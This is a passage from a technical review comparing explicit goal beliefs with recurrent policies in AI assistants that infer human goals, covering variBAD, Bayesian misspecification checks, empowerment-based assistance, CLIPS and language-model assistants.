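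Most other recent assistants with explicit beliefs still start from a list of goals. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) handles people who switch goals mid-task, but gives the robot a complete list of goals and a set of known ways to achieve them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also updates a belief over listed goals, and averages over several possible human policies for each goal, which makes the update less dependent on a single human model. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* sets the parameters of its human model using 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets. These beliefs are much simpler to interpret than a latent variable, but all three methods depend on someone being able to write the list of goals.

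### Planning with a learned belief

variBAD leaves all the work of choosing actions to a policy trained on reward, which was the weak point in Minecraft. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, combine a variational belief with a planner. Before each action, the planner runs several imagined futures in parallel. In each one, it draws an action from the policy, predicts the reward and the next state, and passes them through the encoder to update the belief. It regularly drops unpromising futures and copies promising ones. The policy then learns to imitate the actions that survive.

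Updating the belief inside the imagined futures lets the planner account for the value of information. If looking behind a door would reveal the goal, the futures that start with the door collect more reward later, so the planner favours opening it even though that gives no reward itself. De Vries and colleagues note that an earlier planning extension of variBAD kept the belief fixed while it planned. Their planner also corrects for errors in the learned belief by drawing several values of m and giving more weight to those that better predict the latest observation, which amounts to one step of Bayes' rule.

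De Vries and colleagues tested planning with a learned belief on a grid with an uncertain goal and on a search for the highest point of an unknown function. In the grid, going from 8 imagined futures of one step each to 32 futures of four steps each significantly improved the agent's performance across 30 training runs. In the search task, more planning made the agent slightly worse, perhaps because the noise in a small plan encouraged exploration. RL² failed to learn either task, which they say may be due to poor tuning. The experiment therefore shows that planning can help an agent with a learned belief, but not that such an agent beats a recurrent policy. They describe the results as preliminary and the tasks as small.

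An assistant could plan by search, as AssistanceZero does, without goal labels if its decoder predicted both the human's next action, like MeLIBA's, and the reward, like variBAD's. AssistanceZero's search uses the same two predictions, but it computes the reward using a goal predictor trained on labelled house plans. The simulator computes the reward of every action during training, so a decoder could learn to predict it without access to a plan. No published study appears to have tried this combination in an assistance game. Such a study would show how much of AssistanceZero's success depends on the labels.

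## Is the recurrent policy at fault, or only its tuning?

In single-agent tasks, tuning and network design explain much of the recurrent policy's poor record. Carefully built recurrent policies trained on reward alone have matched methods with explicit beliefs on most benchmarks. But none of those benchmarks involves helping a person, and assistance adds difficulties that tuning may not remove.

### Eighteen environments out of 21

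Many papers that propose a specialised method include a recurrent policy as a baseline and report that it did badly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, noticed that almost no two of these papers implemented the baseline in the same way. They wrote one careful implementation and tested it on 21 environments used by the designers of six specialised methods. It did at least as well as the specialised method on 18 of them.

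Fourteen of the environments compare the recurrent policy with a method that infers the hidden state explicitly. In eight of them, a simulated robot has to run without seeing either its positions or its velocities. The recurrent policy beat VRM, which learns a variational model of the environment, on seven of these eight when both trained for the same number of steps. The other six use variBAD for comparison. The remaining seven environments have little bearing on beliefs, because they compare the recurrent policy with memoryless policies or a method for delayed rewards.

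The recurrent policy matched or beat the version of variBAD that reuses stored data on all three tasks. Compared with the original version, which uses PPO, it did better when a two-legged robot had to run in a hidden direction and worse when the robot was a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. These two losses are weak evidence about whether explicit beliefs help. Ni and colleagues used algorithms that learn from stored data, and with these bodies such algorithms did worse than PPO even when the agent could see the direction. The recurrent policy probably fell behind because it was worse at learning to run.

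The wins are also limited, because reward nearly identifies the goal in the running tasks. The agent sees its own speed, action and reward, so it can infer from a single step whether the goal is forwards or backwards.

### What the tuning changed

Many earlier implementations gave the policy and the critic a single recurrent memory. Ni and colleagues tested shared and separate memories on two simple tasks, keeping everything else the same. Agents with a shared memory failed to learn, while agents with separate memories succeeded. The critic's and the policy's training signals differed greatly in size, so the critic's errors probably dominated the training of the shared memory.

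The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. TD3 and SAC, which store past episodes and learn from them repeatedly, usually did better than PPO and its relatives. With a simulated ant whose velocity the policy couldn't observe, replacing TD3 with SAC raised the score from 311 to 2,124.

The best context length, the number of consecutive steps the memory trains on at once, varied by task. Cutting it from 64 to 5 more than doubled the score on one walking task, while raising it from 64 to 400 raised the score on a running task by 14%. Adding past rewards to the agent's input raised the score on another walking task from 982 to 1,345, because the rewards revealed the robot's hidden speed. An assistant can't benefit from this last change, since a real person doesn't send it rewards.

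The recurrent PPO assistant in Minecraft had some of these features. It trained on stretches of 64 steps, the length that Ni and colleagues used most often, but its policy and critic shared one network and PPO discarded its old games. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the critic's error a weight of only 0.01, which may have limited any conflict between the two in the shared layers. Switching to stored data would not be simple, because TD3 is designed for continuous actions, and the version of SAC that Ni and colleagues used for discrete actions chose among only three or four, while the Minecraft assistant has 20,000.

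### Equal tuning for the rivals

Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, objected that Ni and colleagues had tuned the recurrent policy much more than its rivals and had tested only one method designed for meta-learning. They gave every method the same search over five learning rates, with three training runs per rate. Three of the four rivals learned to infer the task from labels, and the fourth was a strengthened variBAD.

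The plain recurrent policy was weak in this test. The best method overall was a recurrent hypernetwork, a recurrent network that outputs the weights of another network, and it also trains on reward alone. In the three-colour game, an ordinary recurrent policy would apply the same output weights whatever its memory held, while a recurrent hypernetwork could output one set of weights for going to red blocks and another for going to blue ones. Part of the improvement came from giving the policy the current state directly instead of only through the memory, which is a simpler change. Ni and colleagues had included the same shortcut, and the Minecraft network has a similar bypass around its memory layers.

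One grid world was meant to favour explicit inference. The goal is visible only at the start of each episode, so an end-to-end policy must learn from later reward to remember it. The recurrent hypernetwork still learned faster than every other method, and it performed clearly better on two running tasks. On a walking robot with 65 unknown physical parameters, a method trained on labels did slightly better than the hypernetwork, but that method was among the worst on several other tasks.

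Beck and colleagues also added a task-prediction loss to the recurrent hypernetwork in the grid world, and its return fell. Changing the weight of the loss made little difference. This fits the pattern that goal-prediction heads help mainly when the network hasn't already learned from reward what to remember.

This is the strongest evidence against the need for explicit beliefs, because the best-performing method had no task labels while the competing methods did. But all the tasks are single-agent, and each setting had only three runs.

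### What assistance adds

In these benchmarks, agents earn all their reward through their own actions. An assistant also receives reward for the human's work, which raises the variance of the learning signal but doesn't make the goal harder to infer. Inference is harder because the assistant has to learn from the human's actions instead of from rewards. The evidence each action gives about the goal depends on the human's whole policy, as in the Tetris example of Lazarski and Fisac, and a recurrent policy has to learn this dependence from reward.

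Punishing wrong guesses also raises the variance of the reward. If a block is right with probability 0.6, a reward of +1 or −1 has four times the variance of a reward of +1 or 0. The evidence about the goal is the same either way, but the assistant needs more confidence before it acts, and *MindZero* (2026) notes that helping towards a wrong goal too early can bring large penalties. The punishment can also push the average reward for guessing below zero, which teaches an assistant to do nothing. Beck and colleagues' agents rarely faced that problem. In their hardest memory task, set in Minecraft, a signal at the start shows which way to turn after 16 rooms. A correct turn earns 4 and a wrong one loses 3, so even a random guess earns 0.5 on average.

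Long episodes can raise both the variance and the difficulty of inference. In the Minecraft building game, discounting removes most of the noise from distant rewards, so the length of the agent's memory is the more serious concern. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested memory by showing an agent one bit, then a series of blank observations, and then asking for the bit. Agents with a GRU answered perfectly after delays of up to 128 steps. Agents with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a newer design whose memory fades at learned rates, did so after delays of up to 512. A building game lasts up to 1,500 steps, but the human keeps acting and the half-built house preserves much of the evidence. Length would be a greater problem for an assistant whose user mentions a preference only once.

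A better memory also doesn't solve every problem with long episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that transformers remember well but don't learn which past actions led to a later reward. Newer memory architectures aren't always better, either. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing a GRU with a transformer or a state-space model lowered performance in every case.

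Having very many possible goals makes inference harder and the reward noisier, because placing the same block in the same situation is right in some games and wrong in others. The number of goals alone is a poor measure of this difficulty. A robot that has to run at an unknown speed has infinitely many possible goals, but a single number specifies each one. Identifying one of 10^400 equally likely houses would take about 1,300 bits. Real houses resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far higher than in any of these benchmarks.

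### Can't represent it, needs more data, or gets stuck?

A recurrent policy may do badly because no setting of its weights would work, because it needs more data than it received, or because training settles on a poor policy. These problems need different fixes, and we can't tell from a low score alone which one has occurred.

Recurrent policies rarely fail because their memory cannot represent the past. Wang and colleagues froze the recurrent part of their networks at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. On 18 memory tasks, the frozen LRU averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while a frozen GRU kept about 89% of the trained GRU's score. On seven robot-control settings, the frozen LRU and GRU kept 95% and 92% of the trained versions' scores. An untrained memory can therefore hold enough of the past for many tasks, which is the reservoir effect. However, Wang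 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks such as exact counting, and the three-colour game requires counting.

Xiao's belief-state RWKV is meant to improve what the memory represents by giving the policy and the critic a running uncertainty as well as a running mean. RWKV is a recurrent sequence model that can be trained in parallel, like a transformer. The experiment uses a small stand-in rather than a full RWKV network.

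The wait-or-guess game should favour an explicit uncertainty term, since the amount of noise is hidden. Suppose two readings average +1. The label is almost certainly +1 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but the probability falls to 0.94 at 1.2 and 0.77 at 1.8. An agent that tracks only the average can't tell these cases apart. Still, the uncertainty term made almost no difference. On the noisiest games within the training range it scored 0.822, against 0.820 for the plain recurrent summary, and on games noisier than those in training its stated confidence was only slightly more accurate. Letting the uncertainty control how fast the memory updates didn't improve the scores. The plain summary probably learned what it needed about the noise, or knowing it earned too little reward in this game.

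Xiao also sketches a proof that a belief error of at most ε lowers the policy's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this bound is 800ε. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns can't differ by more than 40 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* offers better evidence that training can get stuck. It compares RL² with an agent that has the same layers, plus decoders used to train its memory to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but only the predictive agent did so on the hardest version of the Tiger problem. In this problem, an agent can give up some reward to listen before choosing between a door that hides a tiger and one that hides treasure. In the hardest version, the sounds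 are unreliable and the tiger moves.

They also differed on an 11-armed bandit in which one arm gives little reward but reveals which other arm gives the most. RL² learned to pull the revealing arm first but did not consistently use the information. An assistant with this fault would ask the user a question and sometimes ignore the reply. The lack of a prediction loss may not be the only cause, because RL²'s policy and critic shared one memory, the arrangement that failed for Ni and colleagues.

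The disputed results can be sorted by the most likely kind of failure:

| Result | Most likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RL² trails the Gittins index with 50 arms | training stops short | the same network matched the index by imitation |
| Recurrent policies fail at parity | training gets stuck | labels fixed it, and five times the training did not help A2C |
| Ni and colleagues lose to variBAD on the ant and humanoid | learning to move, not inference | agents that saw the direction also trailed PPO |
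| RL² pulls the revealing arm but doesn't use the answer consistently | training gets stuck | a prediction loss fixed it |
| Recurrent PPO doesn't help in Minecraft | too little data or training gets stuck | the policy network works when search trains it |

*SkyNet* (2026) takes a middle course. It keeps MuZero's search and recurrent state but also trains the state to predict outcomes. This addresses poor training rather than a network that is too weak.

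### A fair test

A fair comparison would tune both designs equally, trying the same number of settings for each and giving both access to features such as separate memories and hypernetworks. It would choose the settings on one group of training runs and report results from new ones. If 12 settings were equally good and each had four runs, the highest of the 12 averages would exceed the true average by about 0.8 of the standard deviation between runs, just by chance.

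Both designs should train on the same number of simulated steps and be allowed to reuse old games. Computing time should be reported separately, because it can differ even when the number of steps is the same. On one task, the recurrent policy of Ni and colleagues took 12 hours per million steps, while variBAD took 2.3 hours. AssistanceZero runs 100 simulated futures before each training action.

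Both designs should also have equal access to privileged information. If a goal predictor is trained on the true house plan, the recurrent policy's critic should receive the plan during training. Alternatively, neither design should get the plan, and the explicit belief should be trained by predicting the human's actions.

The experiment should then vary only the number of goals. In Minecraft, this could mean training assistants on 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 houses with the same human model, and testing each on the houses it trained on, so that unfamiliar houses don't affect the result. For each set of houses, an assistant that sees the plan would give an upper limit on performance, and an assistant without memory would show how much the history helps.

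If a well-tuned recurrent policy matched the explicit goal predictor at every number of houses, the earlier failure was due to tuning. If it fell behind only as the number of houses grew, the predictor's advantage would come from inferring the goal. If it failed even with two houses, the researchers could remove the penalty for wrong blocks and run it again. Success without the penalty would suggest that the penalty had pushed the policy toward doing nothing early in training, a problem that a goal predictor doesn't fix by itself.

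## How do the two designs cope with goals and people they were not trained on?

Neither design copes well by default. An assistant with an explicit goal belief settles on the listed goal that fits best, often with high confidence, even when the person wants something outside the list or behaves differently than its human model predicts. A recurrent policy can make the same mistake. Designers can inspect an explicit belief, change its prior, and test whether any listed goal explains the person's behavior, but they have no direct way to do these things with a recurrent policy. Some assistants avoid the problem by holding no belief about goals, but they have other weaknesses.

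### A person who wants yellow

Suppose someone adds yellow blocks to the three-colour game, and the person wants the yellow ones. The assistant still assigns probability only to red, blue and green. Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed goals, so the probabilities add up to one even if every listed goal is wrong.

If the yellow blocks lie beyond the red ones, every step toward yellow is also a step toward red. After three steps the belief in red is 0.996, and the assistant collects a red block and loses a point. If the yellow blocks are scattered, the person's steps may go toward red, blue and green equally often. After three such steps, the assistant still has a 78% chance of giving some colour a probability of at least 0.88. After ten, it gives some colour at least 0.97 about half the time. These steps contain no information about the three colours, so the confidence comes from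 the human model, in which a step toward a colour is eight times as likely if that colour is the goal.

A wrong human model can make the assistant overconfident even when the person's goal is on its list. If the person steps toward the goal colour only 40% of the time, a two-step lead for red justifies a belief of 0.47 that the goal is red. An assistant that assumes a more reliable person computes 0.97. The bandit robot did harm in this way when it mistook a learner for an informed person, and the Minecraft assistants depend just as much on their human model, which imitates five people.

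A recurrent policy trained on the same games would probably do no better. If it learned to count steps, it would also collect the leading colour.

### Testing whether any goal fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot treats the push as evidence about which listed preference is correct, but Bobu and colleagues want the robot to check whether any of them is correct.

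Their method uses a common model of a person who acts well but not perfectly:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × C_θ(u))

Here C_θ(u) is the cost of the person's input u if the goal is θ, and β measures how reliably the person chooses low-cost inputs. At β = 0 the inputs are random, and at high β they are nearly optimal. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer it together with the goal. If no listed goal explains the input, the belief shifts toward low values of β, which the robot can take as a sign that it doesn't understand the person.

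A simple version of this check in the three-colour game adds a fourth option, "none of these", under which the person steps toward each colour equally often (β = 0). This option has a prior probability of 0.1, and each colour has 0.3.

| Human's steps | Ordinary belief in the likeliest colour | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, red | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| red, blue, green | 0.33 | 0.34 |
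| four red, three blue, three green | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the ordinary belief is still 0.80 for red, while the extended one almost rules out all three colours. The check fails in the first row. If the yellow blocks lie behind the red ones, red explains the person's steps perfectly, so the assistant has no reason for doubt. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more with richer lists of goals, because almost any single input will then fit some goal. Only a long series of inputs can show that no goal fits all of them. They tested the method on robot-arm movements with few possible preferences.

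An explicit belief also lets designers change the prior without retraining. Suppose a goal predictor trained on equally common colours gives red a probability of 0.8 after one step toward red, and blue and green 0.1 each. If the new user is known to want blue 80% of the time and the other colours 10% each, the designer multiplies each probability by its new prior and rescales. Red and blue then tie at 0.47. A planner can use the corrected belief immediately. A trained policy that takes the belief as input may respond badly if its training never included that belief after those steps. An end-to-end recurrent policy has its prior spread through its weights, so it must be retrained on games with the new mix of goals.

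Checking for unlikely behaviour requires a probability for what the person just did, which not every explicit design provides. AssistanceZero predicts the human's next action, so its designers could monitor how often people take actions to which it gave a low probability. A goal-prediction head alone outputs only goal probabilities, which always add up to one, even when none of the goals fits. Researchers could train a probe to read goal probabilities from a recurrent policy's hidden state, but they would train it on familiar goals too, so its readings for unfamiliar ones would be equally unreliable.

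### Adapting to new tasks

Reward training shapes a recurrent policy's behaviour only on histories that come up in training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) points out that a recurrent network's way of adapting is itself learned, so it is not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar tasks, whereas methods that adapt by gradient descent at least follow a procedure known to improve performance. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues found that meta-learned policies often work only on the exact distribution of tasks they trained on. They trained a population of policies, each robust to a different amount of change in that distribution, and picked the most suitable one at test time.

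*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. RL² and variBAD agents that could run in only one direction, within a narrow range of speeds, learned to run in both directions about as efficiently as agents trained on the wider task from scratch. They did this by continuing to learn from reward. An assistant working with a real person gets no reward, so it can't recover this way, although an action predictor like PALM's could still keep learning.

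### Known and unknown odds

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) explains why even a perfectly trained policy may be too bold with unfamiliar people. It distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. Suppose you must draw one marble from either of two boxes of ten. The left box holds only white marbles, which pay nothing. In one version, the right box holds five green marbles that pay +1 and five red ones that pay −1. In another, it holds blue marbles whose payoff you don't know. If you assume that a blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1, the right box is worth zero on average in both versions, so a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between the boxes. Many people avoid the blue marbles because they don't know what those pay.

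Training a network to maximize average reward produces Bayes-optimal behavior. The network learns one value for each action, without any measure of how much experience supports it. Given a goal or person it wasn't trained on, the network still outputs a value and acts on it.

The remedy relies on separately trained networks giving similar outputs on familiar inputs but tending to give different ones on new inputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 networks on games with white, green and red marbles. They then trained a second policy that saw only the average and the spread of the 20 networks' value estimates for each action. They added blue marbles to this policy's training games, with a reward of −1 in some experiments and +1 in others. At test time they introduced yellow marbles, which neither the networks nor the second policy had been trained on.

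The more yellow marbles a box held, the more the networks disagreed about it. A policy trained with bad blue marbles avoided the yellow ones, while a policy trained with good blue marbles sought them out. The approach also worked in a small room where the agent had to walk to the marbles it wanted. The second policy had learned how to treat disagreement in general, so its response to new things depends on whether the unfamiliar things in its training turned out good or bad.

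Designers could train several assistants in the same way and teach a second policy to wait when the assistants disagree. This would give recurrent policies a warning signal without an explicit belief. It would not help with the person whose yellow blocks lie behind the red ones, because three steps toward red are common in training and all the assistants would agree.

### Listing goals and plans by hand

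At the other end of the range, designers write down the goals, the human model and the inference rule. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes one such assistant, CLIPS, which combines what the person does with what they say.

CLIPS assumes that the person has in mind a joint plan, covering both their own actions and the assistant's, and sometimes states part of it as a request. For every goal on its list, a planner estimates the cost of each joint action, and the human model gives higher probability to actions with lower costs. When the person acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that action under the goal's plan. When the person speaks, it also multiplies by a language model's estimate of how likely those words are as a summary of the plan.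 It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Like the assistant of Fern and colleagues, it never asks a question or takes an action just to learn more.

One of the two test settings is a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, where the person wants one of four gems. The other is a simulated home with six to twelve possible chores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 55 problems, many with vague requests, such as asking for a red key when there are three.

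| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Correct share of the help it chose | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Same inference, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Same inference, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the request | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| 100 human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

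The table covers the gem problems. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true chore a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

A blind guess among four gems gives the true one a probability of 0.25, so actions alone added very little in these problems, and most of the information came from the request. GPT-4V was an early multimodal model that saw one image and answered without examples, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The results show that careful inference works when the list of possible goals and the model of the human are good. They don't show how an end-to-end policy would compare, because none of the methods was a trained recurrent policy.

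The tests also always included the true goal in the list. CLIPS goes through every goal, plan and request one by one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this becomes impractical when there are too many. They suggest sampling likely candidates instead, possibly using a language model to propose them.

### The assistant's own actions as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show why the assistant should not treat its own past actions as evidence about the person's goal, even though the imagined joint plan includes the assistant's part. Suppose one gem requires the assistant to fetch a key and another requires no help. The assistant would stand still on 20% of steps under the plan for the first gem and on 90% under the plan for the second. If the two gems start out equally likely and the assistant has stood still for three steps while it was unsure, counting its own idleness as evidence raises the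 probability of the second gem to 0.99. The assistant then keeps standing still because it infers that it isn't needed.

The person didn't choose those idle steps, so the correct update uses only the person's own actions and words. For an outside observer, the assistant's actions can also be evidence of the goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled an observer who infers a team's goal from both members' moves, and the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with people's.

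A perfectly trained recurrent policy avoids this error without anyone having to identify it, because its own idleness never predicts the goal in its training games. A hand-written belief depends on its designers getting such details right.

### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant can also try to increase a person's control over what happens, whatever the person wants. The usual measure of this control is empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between a person's next actions and the state they lead to:

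E(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides has an empowerment of zero, and someone who can reach eight states has three bits.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. The average number of steps in the table covers only successful attempts.

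| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals listed, one of them true | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Goal inference, two goals listed, neither true | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell listed | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Sees the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |

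Goal inference is best when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. It fails when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, and since waiting gives the assistant no new evidence, neither of them moves again. Listing every cell as a possible goal doesn't help, because the assistant is then too uncertain about where the goal is. Empowerment always frees the person but takes longer. Du and colleagues note that an assistant could use goal inference and switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck.

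In another experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot. One copilot learned from reward alone and had to infer the landing site implicitly from the player's last 20 inputs. Another earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, estimated from how widely ten random continuations spread out. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the reward-only copilot and 33% with the other. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which took away some of the players' control over the side thrusters, but most of them could use the added stability to steer toward the landing site. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and never let it land.

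Counting reachable states works poorly in larger environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains networks to estimate how much the person's current action changes the states that follow, given how the person actually behaves. In grids with five or more blocks, the method, ESR, clearly outperformed the method of Du and colleagues, which did worse than random moves. The paper also tests ESR in Overcooked with a network that imitates human players.

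| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens, but the assistant that inferred the person's reward was a weak baseline. It did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results therefore show that an assistant can be useful without inferring goals, but not that such an assistant beats one that infers goals well. The experiments also didn't involve real people.

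### When influence is not what the person wants

The paper on ESR proves that, over a long enough horizon, higher empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which real goals are not, and a guarantee about the average goal doesn't protect someone with a particular one. In the three-colour game, an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to collect red blocks, and might leave every block in place so that the person could still reach any of them.

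In one Overcooked game, the ESR assistant helped the person fill an empty pot although another pot was nearly full, because this gave the person's choice more effect. The main objection, which the paper raises, is that people often want things that reduce their options. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel, but an assistant should not discourage them for that reason.

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to empower one user in small grids that also contained a bystander. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves the rest of the team with fewer options. An assistant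 that infers one user's goals, rather than being trained to empower them, could cause the same problem.

### Learning replies instead of goals

The assistant in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also needs no list of goals. In each round the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes one action. The assistant responds with one action, and both see the reward. The assistant keeps a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action. In a version of the three-colour game, one learner would learn which colour brings reward when the person steps left. If yellow blocks are available, it can learn to collect those too.

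The guarantee of about 63% of the best possible reward requires more of the human than of the assistant. The human must follow an algorithm that works out a good pair of policies from past goals, plays the human's half, and changes the pair only rarely so that the assistant can catch up. Almost any learner can then play the assistant. According to the paper's summary, any "no-regret" algorithm works, meaning one whose average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The theorem also requires the learner to keep up when the best choice changes from time to time.

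The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of choosing the best set of replies, not from the assistant's ignorance. Suppose there are ten goals but only three human actions. The assistant can attach just one reply to each action, so the pair has to find the three replies that together serve the ten goals best. Each extra reply adds less when the others already serve most goals, which lets an efficient algorithm guarantee at least 63% of the value of the best choice. Guaranteeing more is intractable in the worst case, even for a single planner that controls both players.

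The average loss per round shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes only four times as many. The assistant also has to see its reward after every round, which it usually can't do when working with real people. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer tasks with one fixed goal, such as building a house, to future work.

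### A person who takes the robot's belief into account

In Lazarski and Fisac's Tetris example, a robot that starts with a belief of 0.3 in the first shape builds the second one whatever the person does. They fix this by having the robot model the person as someone who thinks about what the robot will conclude.

The robot reasons in steps. It starts with a person who builds as if alone, then imagines a simple robot that learns from that person and usually, but not always, picks the better reply. Next it imagines a person who anticipates that simple robot. The first shape needs the next two blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The simple robot is torn after a side placement, but after a top placement it knows that the person wants the second shape. With a typical amount of randomness in its replies, the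 person's expected scores are:

| Person wants | Places block at the side | Places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape should therefore place the block on top, where the robot can't misread it. Only someone who wants the first shape would choose the side. The real robot makes the same inference, so it treats a side placement as proof of the first shape, whatever its starting belief. The pair then scores 2 for either shape, the same as if the robot had been told the goal at the start.

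This corrects a wrong prior in a single step if the true goal is on the list. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the result is optimal when every goal has human actions of its own and using them doesn't reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks this condition in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The condition can't hold if there are more goals than human actions at that step, so it fails when a person has to indicate one of thousands of house plans by placing one block.

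The method can do worse than the simple robot if the person doesn't think about the robot. Someone who wants the second shape and builds as if alone will place the block at the side half the time, and the robot will take this as proof of the first. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 in the first shape, its reply to a side placement by such a person earns 0.92 on average, while the simple robot's reply earns 1.08. Other researchers have criticised this kind of robot for depending on whether people mean their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot responds more strongly to what people do even when the model is wrong, which leaves people better able to steer it. They support this with calculations over many starting beliefs and levels of human rationality, not with tests on people.

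## Do language-model assistants need a written-out model of the user's goal?

An assistant built on a language model can act directly on the whole interaction so far, or it can first write down what the user might want, weigh the possibilities and act. Writing the goal down has helped most when a good choice requires calculating over everything the user has revealed. It has added little when the interaction already contains the answer, and an assistant that replaces the interaction with its written summary often does worse. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and few studies vary only whether the model writes the goal down.

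### What pretraining changes

A recurrent network starts with random weights and has to learn from its training games that a user's step toward red is evidence that the user wants red. A language model starts with a broad prior over human goals, because its training text links things like plates and forks with setting a table. It can also propose goals that no designer listed. Its first attempts to help are better than random, so early training should be less likely to teach it to do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games instead of on annotators' ratings.

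The prior covers what people usually want, which leaves a lot to learn about a particular person. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from image requests and measured how many a model could restore. Without asking anything, the language model Qwen3-8B restored 14.8%. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested models that see which flights a user picks and then recommend the next one. Before training on the task, the models chose among three flights at close to chance, so pretraining had not taught them to update on the user's choices.

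### Learning goals that explain behaviour

*MindZero* trains a small language model to list possible goals with probabilities after each thing a person does. The training needs no labels for the true goal. It uses the reward

R = Σᵢ qᵢ log[ P(a | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ) ] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a goal the model has written and qᵢ is the probability the model gave it. P(a | mᵢ) is the probability of everything the person has done if that were the goal, and P(mᵢ) is the prior. This is the lower bound that variBAD maximises, with written goals in place of a latent vector. As before, the exact belief scores highest after one step toward red in the three-colour game. The last term rewards spreading the probabilities out. Without it, the exact belief would score −1.74 and certainty about red would score −1.32, so training would push the model toward certainty.

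A planner computes the action probabilities in the gridworld task. In the household task, a much larger language model estimates both the action probabilities and the prior. The prior matters because a goal that includes every object in the home would make almost any action look likely. The prior also gives a low score to goals such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

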